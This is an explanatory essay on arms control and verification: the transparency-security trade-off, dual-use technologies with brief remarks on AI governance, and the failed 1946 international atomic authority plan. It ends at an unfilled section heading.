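# Arms control agreements and their effect on large-scale technology programmes, including AI

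## What arms control is and why rivals rarely agree to it

In arms control, states, often rivals, agree to limit weapons or their testing, production or use. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. Such agreements can also affect technology, because modern weapons come from very large technical programmes whose rockets, reactors and laboratories usually have civilian uses too. A treaty may stop such a programme, shrink it or leave it unchanged, and some enemies have built things together after signing treaties. Governments and researchers now ask whether agreements between rivals could limit, or support, the largest efforts to develop artificial intelligence.

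A large programme is a technical effort, such as the Apollo moon landings, that needs state-scale money, staff and facilities over years. A joint programme is a large programme that two or more states fund, build or run together, such as the International Space Station. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, using satellites, spies, inspectors or data that the other party hands over. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline, a notification or a data exchange, that reduces suspicion without limiting capability. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of the Vienna Document, a European agreement from the end of the Cold War that still helped reduce military risks after relations between Washington and Moscow had soured.

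Some writers use "arms control" more broadly. The most widely accepted definition, from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. This includes hotlines. The narrower sense is more useful for studying what happens to a technical programme, because a hotline doesn't place limits on one.

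### What an agreement can do to a programme

An agreement can act on a large programme in several ways.

- It can block the programme: work stops, or never starts, because the agreement forbids it.
- It can limit or redirect it. The programme carries on at a smaller size, or its money and engineers move to something the agreement still allows.
- It can enable a programme that rivalry had ruled out, for instance by calming relations enough for two states to share rockets or reactors.
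- It can create one, when the agreement itself sets up a shared laboratory, agency or construction project.
- It can leave the programme untouched, so that cost, engineering or domestic politics decides its fate.
- It can hide the programme: the forbidden work goes on in secret.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the states had never signed, so each of these claims needs a counterfactual, a reasoned account of that alternative. If a government cancels a rocket a year after joining a treaty that bans it, the treaty may be the cause. But the rocket may also have been over budget, or its backers may have lost an election, and the government may have used the treaty to justify a decision it was already going to make. Similarly, a programme that a treaty seems to "leave untouched" might have grown much larger without it. Budgets and plans from before the signing help to build a counterfactual,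 as does the record of what governments did once the agreement weakened or ended.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, observe that for over a decade after the Washington treaty limited large warships, the great powers spent less on them while continuing the kinds of arming it left unrestricted. Because the same governments made both choices in the same years and under the same economic pressures, this is decent evidence that the treaty had an effect. It isn't proof, since admirals might have been losing interest in battleships anyway as aircraft improved.

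### Why enemies would want limits at all

Schelling and Halperin started from the idea that enemies can have interests in common. If two states each buy the same new weapon, the balance between them is unchanged and both are poorer. If each fears a surprise attack from the other, both may be readier to shoot first in a crisis than either would like. States can see the benefit of avoiding these outcomes without becoming friendlier or deeply trusting each other. Egel and Vaynman argue that each state needs to judge that the other also sees something to gain.

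The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of world production, by the figures Coe and Vaynman cite. They see in arms races the same puzzle that theorists have long seen in war, which is why two sides would take such an expensive route to a settlement they could in principle have negotiated beforehand. Yet Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Even that count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

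Even people who favour arms control disagree about its purpose. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, traces the disagreement to rival theories of what causes war. Those who blame the influence of arms makers and military establishments want disarmament, which means reducing weapons and eventually dismantling the organisations and habits that produce them. Those who blame certain weapons, especially those that reward striking first, want stability, so they would ban the dangerous types and permit the ones that favour defence. A third camp thinks some states are simply more aggressive than others and wants arms control to keep the peaceful states at an advantage over the dangerous ones.

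All three positions have well-known weaknesses. Disarmament may remove the forces that deter an attack. The stability position assumes that people can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones, which scholars have disputed for decades. If the aim is advantage, it is hard to see why the disadvantaged side would sign. Maurer answers that rivals often value different things. In 1922 the United States got a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, and Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan the stronger power close to home.

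The pursuit of advantage also explains much of why treaties redirect competition. According to Maurer, a state that signs for advantage may be trying to postpone a competition until conditions suit it better, move it to an area where it is strong (from land to sea, say), or turn a race in numbers into a race in quality. Such a state treats the treaty as temporary, though its partner may regard it as permanent. Officials within one government also differ, as did the Americans who backed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, some of whom wanted stability and others advantage. A state's signature on a limit therefore does not show that it wanted the programme to end.

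### The transparency-security trade-off

Rivals seldom agree to arms control, even when both could gain from it. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can let its rival inspect it. With enough inspectors in enough places, cheating would be detected at once and neither side would need to trust the other. A complete explanation must therefore account for why states refuse inspectors.

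Their explanation is that inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also weaken the inspected state by revealing its secrets. They call this the transparency-security trade-off and model it formally with two states. State A watches state B, which may arm. In each round, A either takes some costly action against B (an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up) or offers to settle their dispute. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It then decides whether to invest in new weapons, at a cost k and with a probability λ of success. If B invests, A learns of it with probability τ, which is higher when B has let inspectors in than when A has only its own spies and satellites.

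B will keep a deal only if honesty pays at least as well as secret cheating. In slightly simplified notation the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the surplus, the total value the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it, and δ discounts future payoffs. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. This can happen either because the weapons work and everyone learns of them (λ), or because they do not yet work but A detects the attempt (τ(1 − λ)). A stronger temptation requires a higher τ, and Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ the transparency requirement.

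Sometimes A's own intelligence is good enough to verify that B is complying. B can then stay closed to inspectors, and the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise, B has to allow inspections, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. A must not learn so much from the inspections that it would rather use the knowledge, by attacking or by building weapons that exploit B's weak points, than keep honouring the deal. This requirement limits how open B can be. An open deal is possible only if verifying compliance takes less openness than that limit.

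On this account, if inspection revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and however slow A's response to it. With perfect monitoring, B's cheating would leave both sides where they would have been with no deal, so A would risk nothing by signing. Neither hostility nor the temptation to cheat would therefore be enough by itself to prevent agreement.

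A simplified example, with invented numbers that are not Coe and Vaynman's, shows how the inspections needed to deter cheating can expose too much for a state to accept a deal. Suppose that cheating on a ban gains a state 30, whether or not it is caught, and that being caught brings a punishment worth 60. If inspectors catch cheating with probability p, cheating is worth 30 − 60p on average, so the state gains nothing on average by cheating once p reaches 50%. Suppose complying also saves the state the 20 it would have spent on weapons. If inspections strict enough to give a 50% chance of detection expose secrets worth 15, the state comes out 5 ahead and a deal is possible. If they expose secrets worth 25, the state comes out 5 behind and refuses, even if it is just as willing to comply honestly.

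If satellites alone can provide the 50% chance of detection, the state keeps the whole 20 without admitting anyone. If the gain from cheating rises to 48, detection has to reach 80%, which requires more inspectors and exposes more secrets. The example simplifies the model by treating lost secrets as a fixed loss. In Coe and Vaynman's account, they do harm because A cannot credibly promise not to use them.

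How harsh the trade-off is depends on the physical character of what the agreement limits and on what else inspectors would find. To verify a ban on producing the uranium and plutonium for bombs, inspectors need to watch a few large, slow plants, but to verify a ban on assembling bombs from freely available material, they might have to search any number of military bases for a small activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. A state with a free press, whose relevant factories belong to civilian firms, reveals little by opening them, while a closed state whose army runs the sites risks revealing far more.

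### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three episodes, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The sites inspectors most needed to see included his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work and were also where he slept. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, also ran his personal protection. Nearly all the obstructed visits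 involved sites of this sort, and on captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime.

American officials took the refusals as a sign of guilt. They had some reason to, because Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders learned of the concealed work only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

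Coe and Vaynman state that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, the United States would have had its assurance, and there would have been no war. The first step is well supported, but the last is less certain because it assumes that weapons were Washington's overriding concern. A government already plotting Saddam's removal may have wanted more than assurance about weapons. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, established that the programmes had ended. Its finding shows that an inspection could settle the matter, but because the group worked under a military occupation, it does not show how a sitting government could have allowed one.

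The years between the world wars offer a cleaner comparison, because the same governments dealt with several kinds of weapon at once. They limited large warships in the Washington treaty and again in the London treaty of 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspection, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscription could turn civilians into soldiers quickly and a factory making commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. The Allies had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles and thought that the supervision worked, but Britain would not accept the same at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If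 inspectors had revealed the shortage, France in particular might have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

A rival explanation is that states limited warships because they saw them as offensive weapons. Maurer reads the Washington treaty partly as an effort to favour defence in the Pacific. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman describe searching for this motive in conference transcripts and in the internal discussions of British and American officials. They found plenty of argument about which arms were offensive, but little sign that it determined which arms were limited. States may well have hoped for a defensive balance but been able to agree only on limits to what they could count from a distance.

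During the Cold War, both superpowers explicitly described the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more frequent and thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also disclose more American secrets. The Soviet Union made much the same point in a 1959 proposal to the United Nations. Moscow accepted inspectors in Antarctica that year, where its military secrets were not at risk, so ideology alone is unlikely to explain why it repeatedly refused them elsewhere.

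The INF negotiations come closest to an experiment in how verification affects agreement. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, because satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors would see inside the most sensitive American plants, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, they asked for access to a single production facility and devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The two sides then signed the treaty. The missiles had changed little since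 the first round, but verification now required each side to reveal less. Because the Soviet leadership had also changed, it is difficult to say how much the sensor contributed.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that the cases are important, but it does not measure how much spending the trade-off caused. They say the trade-off should ease with an outside inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, better remote sensing, and more open societies. All three have limits. The outside inspector works only if nobody has infiltrated the inspectorate, and the arrangement in Iraq broke down because someone had.

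### Which technologies are hardest to limit

Almost every military technology is dual-use, meaning that it also has civilian uses. States have still limited ships, rockets and nuclear material, so dual use cannot be the whole reason a technology is beyond control, although people often cite it as the reason. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) break the idea into two parts that relate directly to the trade-off.

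Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on whether the two look different, whether they are developed separately, how states deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. The lower the distinguishability, the more inspection a deal needs. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in a state's armed forces and civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. High integration makes inspection expose more secrets, because an inspector who comes to examine one item will see much else. In the invented example above, low distinguishability raises the level of detection that inspectors must achieve, and high integration raises the value of the secrets from 15 to 25.

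To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a dataset of 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. Some of these changed character over time, so the dataset contains 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Main obstacle | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Little from the technology itself | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on early space technology |
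| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Detecting violations | 6 | Agreements on nuclear and chemical technology, with close inspection or a narrow scope; none on early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Exposing secrets | 16 | Many agreements, for instance on warships and aircraft, that rely on national intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Both | 5 | Almost no agreements: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

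Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row the dead zone. A deal there needs intrusive inspection, which the parties cannot risk.

Nuclear technology shows how having few uses can make inspection easier to accept. Inspection is necessary because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the military. When West Germany considered inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, its officials worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear field but raised no concerns about their wider defences. They also saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

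The superpowers negotiated over anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 and failed to agree each time. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that no one could verify a comprehensive ban because so many systems had some anti-satellite capability, and that the inspections that might help would disclose too much.

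Vaynman and Volpe argue that worsening relations between the superpowers, the obvious alternative explanation, do not fully explain why the first talks stalled. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same two governments had signed a treaty on ballistic missiles. If politics alone had been to blame, both negotiations should have suffered. Comparing the two negotiations makes a much stronger argument than only pointing to bad relations.

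The theory also challenges part of Coe and Vaynman's account. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and the talks failed, but by 1972 the superpowers had agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. By about 1970 its missiles sat in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. American analysts preparing a 1971 intelligence estimate could easily tell them apart. Both changes presumably helped, but because they came in the same few years, it is hard to separate their effects.

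The dataset has weaknesses. The most favourable category contains only two episodes. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves, and several episodes neither support nor contradict the theory. They also count the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as support because it had serious verification problems, although it is a signed treaty in an area where they expect treaties to fail. If both the absence of an agreement and a weak agreement fit the prediction, it is hard to refute. Still, the general pattern holds up well, and it gives a reason for caution about artificial intelligence, which Vaynman and Volpe expect to fall in the dead zone. For such technologies they suggest rules on what states do rather than on what they possess, although a violation would then be discovered only after it had happened.

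### Timing, trust and opposed aims

The character of a technology changes slowly, so it does not easily explain why agreements tend to arrive suddenly, often after years of deadlock. Vaynman's book offers an explanation. She argues that upheaval in a rival's domestic politics, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes agreements more likely. The upheaval only has to make outsiders less sure of their assumptions about the rival, even if it does not bring reformers to power.

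A government that is 90% certain its rival would cheat will not bother to negotiate. If turmoil in the rival's capital lowers that figure towards 50%, cooperation becomes a reasonable risk, provided that strict inspection limits the damage if the rival does cheat. Vaynman calls this path risking. In the other path, hedging, a government that trusted its partner's restraint and relied on an informal understanding becomes less sure, and wants a written agreement with a light exchange of information. Both paths lead to an agreement, but only risking leads to intrusive inspection. Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. Three months earlier, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leadership meant to cooperate.

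This runs against the common view that uncertainty breeds conflict. It fits reasonably well with the trade-off, which determines how risky inspection is, while doubt about the rival affects whether a government will accept that risk. But political upheaval can at most make an agreement possible, because upheaval is common and arms control is rare. Vaynman's cases include India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt, as well as the superpowers. This wider range matters because the end of the Cold War was unusual in so many ways that it fits almost any theory.

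Kydd (2000) gives trust a larger role than Coe and Vaynman's model, in which good enough monitoring makes the other side's character irrelevant. Kydd asks how states might come to trust each other, and answers that they can send costly signals, steps that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. A government that pulls its tanks back from a border takes a real risk if its neighbour is hostile, and gives up what it would need for an attack. Kydd finds that reassurance can work between trustworthy states if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. He applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's policy at the end of the Cold War. By the same logic, a rival learns little from a hotline, which requires almost no sacrifice, and more from the destruction of missiles in front of its inspectors.

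Scholars disagree about whether such signals are available when states need them. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe it, one school of realists holds that states must always assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Others reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that involves enough sacrifice to be believed but is still safe enough to risk. If the pessimists are right, agreements will have to rest on verification alone, and the trade-off will rule out most of them.

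In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while Russia and China want to overturn it, and that no treaty can bridge that difference. He points to a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating, and to the large build-up of Soviet missiles that followed the 1972 treaty on missile defences. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control works best when states need it least. The United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France, for example, but does not need them. Trachtenberg accepts talks between rivals, as long as nobody expects them to become negotiations.

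The cheating is real, but it has not always had the effect Trachtenberg expects. Egel and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty when relations were bad and it was in breach of two earlier agreements, and that the breaches were not settled until 1989. Trachtenberg's argument from the Soviet missile build-up is weaker than it looks. The build-up came after the treaty limiting missile defences, but the timing alone does not show what effect the treaty had. He does not ask how large the build-up would have been if the United States had been free to build defences that Soviet missiles had to overwhelm.

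Opposed aims are not enough to rule out arms control. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A and B want opposite ends of the same dispute, and deals are still possible. Trachtenberg's central claim holds only if Moscow or Beijing would rather pursue an arms race than accept any settlement on offer, even one that gave them as much as the race would and cost them less. That may be true of some weapons at some times. Vaynman and Volpe themselves remark that China seems unwilling to discuss limits until it has caught up with the United States. But whether a government has this preference depends on the government and the weapon, and general hostility does not establish it.

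## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was also a plan for a joint programme. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make the explosive for a bomb. The plan would have barred states from doing that work on their own. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and both countries continued their own weapons programmes while their diplomats argued about the plan.

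In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, wanted a policy to take to it. He appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the task to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public agency that built dams and sold electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, taught the others the science and did most of the drafting. In March, after about seven weeks' work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

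### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants unanimously rejected a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors, which had been many people's first thought in 1945 and their own starting point. Civilian and military nuclear work overlapped so much that a country under such a ban could legally mine uranium and run a reactor that made plutonium, as long as it used the plutonium for power. Inspectors would have had to show that the country intended to use it for something else.

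Barnard and colleagues thought that inspectors would need to understand each plant as well as the people who ran it. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. These inspectors would have to check employees as well as meters, and someone would have to keep track of where a country's scientists worked, and probably its students too. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anybody else would. They also doubted that good engineers would take a job looking for other people's bad faith. Without good engineers, the inspectors would soon fall behind the technology and might not recognise a new kind of plant.

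Rivalry worried the consultants more than any of this. A country with its own enrichment plants and reactors is partway to a bomb, and its rivals know it. Their suspicion gives them a reason to start secret work, even if they signed the ban in good faith. Prompt detection of cheating is enough in Coe and Vaynman's model, but the consultants wanted warning early enough for other countries to act before any bombs existed. Inspectors in a working plutonium plant could not guarantee this.

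They still regarded inspection as vital. Their aim was to find an arrangement that left the inspectors with much less to do.

### What the Authority would own

The consultants' solution depended on uranium. In 1946, it was the only known natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms cause others to split. Both bombs and reactors use this reaction. Thorium could also be turned into explosive, but only with a lot of uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich ores of both occurred in few places, so whoever controlled the ore could control every later step. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into explosive, or building the weapon.

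| Activity | Who could do it | Consultants' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium, and making and extracting plutonium | The Authority only | Produces the explosive |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
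| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Countries and companies, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong kind |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Countries and companies, under licence and some supervision | Turning one reactor's fuel into a few bombs would take two or three years |

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on the dangerous work. Some modern plans for joint AI development copy this design. The Authority would own or lease the ore deposits, take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and build others elsewhere. It would study explosives itself, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone about how someone might cheat. It would also lease fuel to countries for their own reactors. Its engineers would visit those reactors to give technical advice and would check for problems while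 they were there.

Under this monopoly, nobody would have to judge a government's intentions. If a country opened a uranium mine, it would break the rules whatever the mine's stated purpose, and other governments would have warning long before there was a bomb. The consultants knew that a government might seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and that a United Nations guard could offer only token resistance. They therefore wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries. A seizure would be an unmistakable sign of plans for war, and the other countries need not fall behind because they would have similar plants within their borders.

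This protection would also have put the means of making bombs in countries that had none. If the arrangement had broken down, several states would have entered the arms race from roughly equal positions, and the United States would have lost its large lead.

The lower half of the table was also doubtful because it relied on denaturing, which meant mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope (a different form of the same element) so that it would still run a reactor but would not explode. The consultants conceded that a country could undo this with a large technical effort, and other scientists soon called the idea impractical. By 9 April, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had called together a group of its leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered, according to a Department of State press release of that date, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*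 (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the hope was misguided. Without denaturing, large power reactors belong with the dangerous activities. The consultants already expected about half of all nuclear power to come from the Authority's own plants, as a by-product of making fuel for the rest. If large reactors were classed as dangerous, the Authority would have had to produce nearly all of it.

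The plan also required a great deal of openness. The Authority's geologists would need the right to resurvey any region whenever new knowledge justified it. The consultants suggested that an international court might ask a government to open a suspicious site. Their plan needed fewer inspectors, but a closed country would still have had to let foreigners prospect across its territory.

### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

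The consultants left most of the timetable to the negotiators. The Authority would take charge of ore first and factories later, and would deal with explosives last. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but the consultants did not say when. In its covering letter, Acheson's committee considered what the United States would reveal just by discussing the plan. It thought the information might save as much as a year for a country capable of building a bomb within five years.

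In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to represent the United States on the commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals, and on 14 June he presented his own version, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as more hawkish and friendlier to business. It left mining and refining to private companies. Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to have no veto over that punishment. He also insisted that the process begin with a survey of Soviet resources, during which the United States would disclose nothing comparable. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were in place.

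*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, contrasts the consultants' reliance on trust with Baruch's reliance on enforcement. The contrast is fair with regard to punishment, but it makes the earlier plan sound gentler on the Soviet Union than it was. Like Baruch, the consultants wanted to deal with ore first and would have let the United States go on making bombs for an unspecified time. Baruch kept this order of events, which already favoured the United States, and made it harder to bargain over.

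Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that put disarmament before international controls. States would agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy the ones they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law. One United Nations committee would organise exchanges of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

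Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection first and trust the Americans to disarm later, while Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm first, with no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow never expected Gromyko's proposal to succeed, and made it for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

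### From the vote to the Soviet test

Neither side moved far over the following months. In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked the plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. An international monopoly without the Soviet Union would have been worthless, so everyone understood the abstentions as a veto.

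The talks continued for almost three years after the vote. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the Security Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted that it had reached a stalemate. The General Assembly asked it to keep trying, but the talks stopped in November 1949.

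By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence officers and military planners. The American arsenal had grown from about seven bombs at the end of 1946 to 50 in 1948. The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb, which uses the fusion of light atoms, and exploded its first such device in November 1952. The consultants had expected fusion to remain out of reach on earth for the foreseeable future. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

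### Why the plan failed

The dispute over the order of steps is the most visible explanation for the plan's failure. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected in 1946 that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its ore, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Wallace was right about the imbalance, but a better timetable might not have removed it. With bombs on only one side, almost any first step would have favoured one government over the other. The two governments also behaved as if more than the timetable divided them. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, and the Soviet Union had much the same aim.

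Baruch's stand on the veto probably mattered less than the time he spent on it suggests. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules were. But the veto still mattered to Moscow, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation thought that any controlling body would in practice probably be American.

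The American monopoly did more damage, because it made failure seem acceptable. Many officials thought the bomb would let them defend Europe with a much smaller army and put diplomatic pressure on other countries. They also expected the monopoly to last. From late 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. Two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up in four, which proved almost exactly right.

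The talks stopped three months after the 1949 Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly, and the United States set out to build a bigger bomb. This suggests that the monopoly was not the main obstacle to agreement, since its end should then have made agreement easier. The evidence is inconclusive, however, because by 1949 the two countries had also been through the Berlin blockade and the founding of NATO, and the United States still had a large lead in weapons.

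Soviet secrecy was at least as serious an obstacle. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and in this case he had good reason. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and American war planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the country. A survey of Soviet uranium and nuclear sites would have given them much of the information they lacked. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's existence, which makes this an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off. The consultants' original plan faced the same difficulty, since the Authority could not work without the geological survey.

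Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and historians doubt that he would have agreed to any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. But he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his weapons either, so the Soviet programme was partly a response to American behaviour. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before they rejected Baruch's version. It is therefore possible that Baruch ruined a real chance, but the Soviets risked nothing by expressing interest, and their scientists were already at work on a bomb.

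Politics in Washington partly explains why the American offer hardened. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946 and turned the public against sharing anything. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. The scientists who might have fought for the consultants' version were busy with a separate dispute over whether the military or civilians should run atomic energy at home. The United States might have made a more generous offer in a calmer political climate, but it could not have forced Stalin to accept.

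Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes could have made the plan fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or two superpowers of roughly equal strength. Their study relies mainly on American history, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side, and they warn that it is a single case. Even so, Stalin's commitment to a bomb and his refusal to admit foreigners together seem enough to explain the failure. American reluctance to disarm while war remained possible may well have been enough too. Because the Authority never existed, the episode provides little evidence about whether one could work if rivals agreed to create it.

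### Secrecy and half-hearted support

The plan got further than its radicalism would suggest. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only nuclear power, had formally offered to give up its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the memory of a terrible war and the prestige of the atomic scientists. But much of the support was tenuous or cynical. Byrnes appointed Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to one that required real concessions, and if the talks failed, they wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame. By mid-1947, even Oppenheimer thought negotiation was hopeless and had asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

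Secrecy made it harder for the Americans to judge their own position. Groves could win arguments by hinting at what he knew. His twenty-year estimate owed a good deal to a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. Because he would not discuss that effort, few people could challenge his reasoning. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, though the country would have only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were.

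Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from this that secrecy produces bad decisions and often works against cooperation. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain, partly because they themselves suggest that credible news of Soviet progress might have triggered a war. Better-informed officials might have tried harder to reach a treaty, but some might also have pushed harder for an attack.

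### The agency that survived

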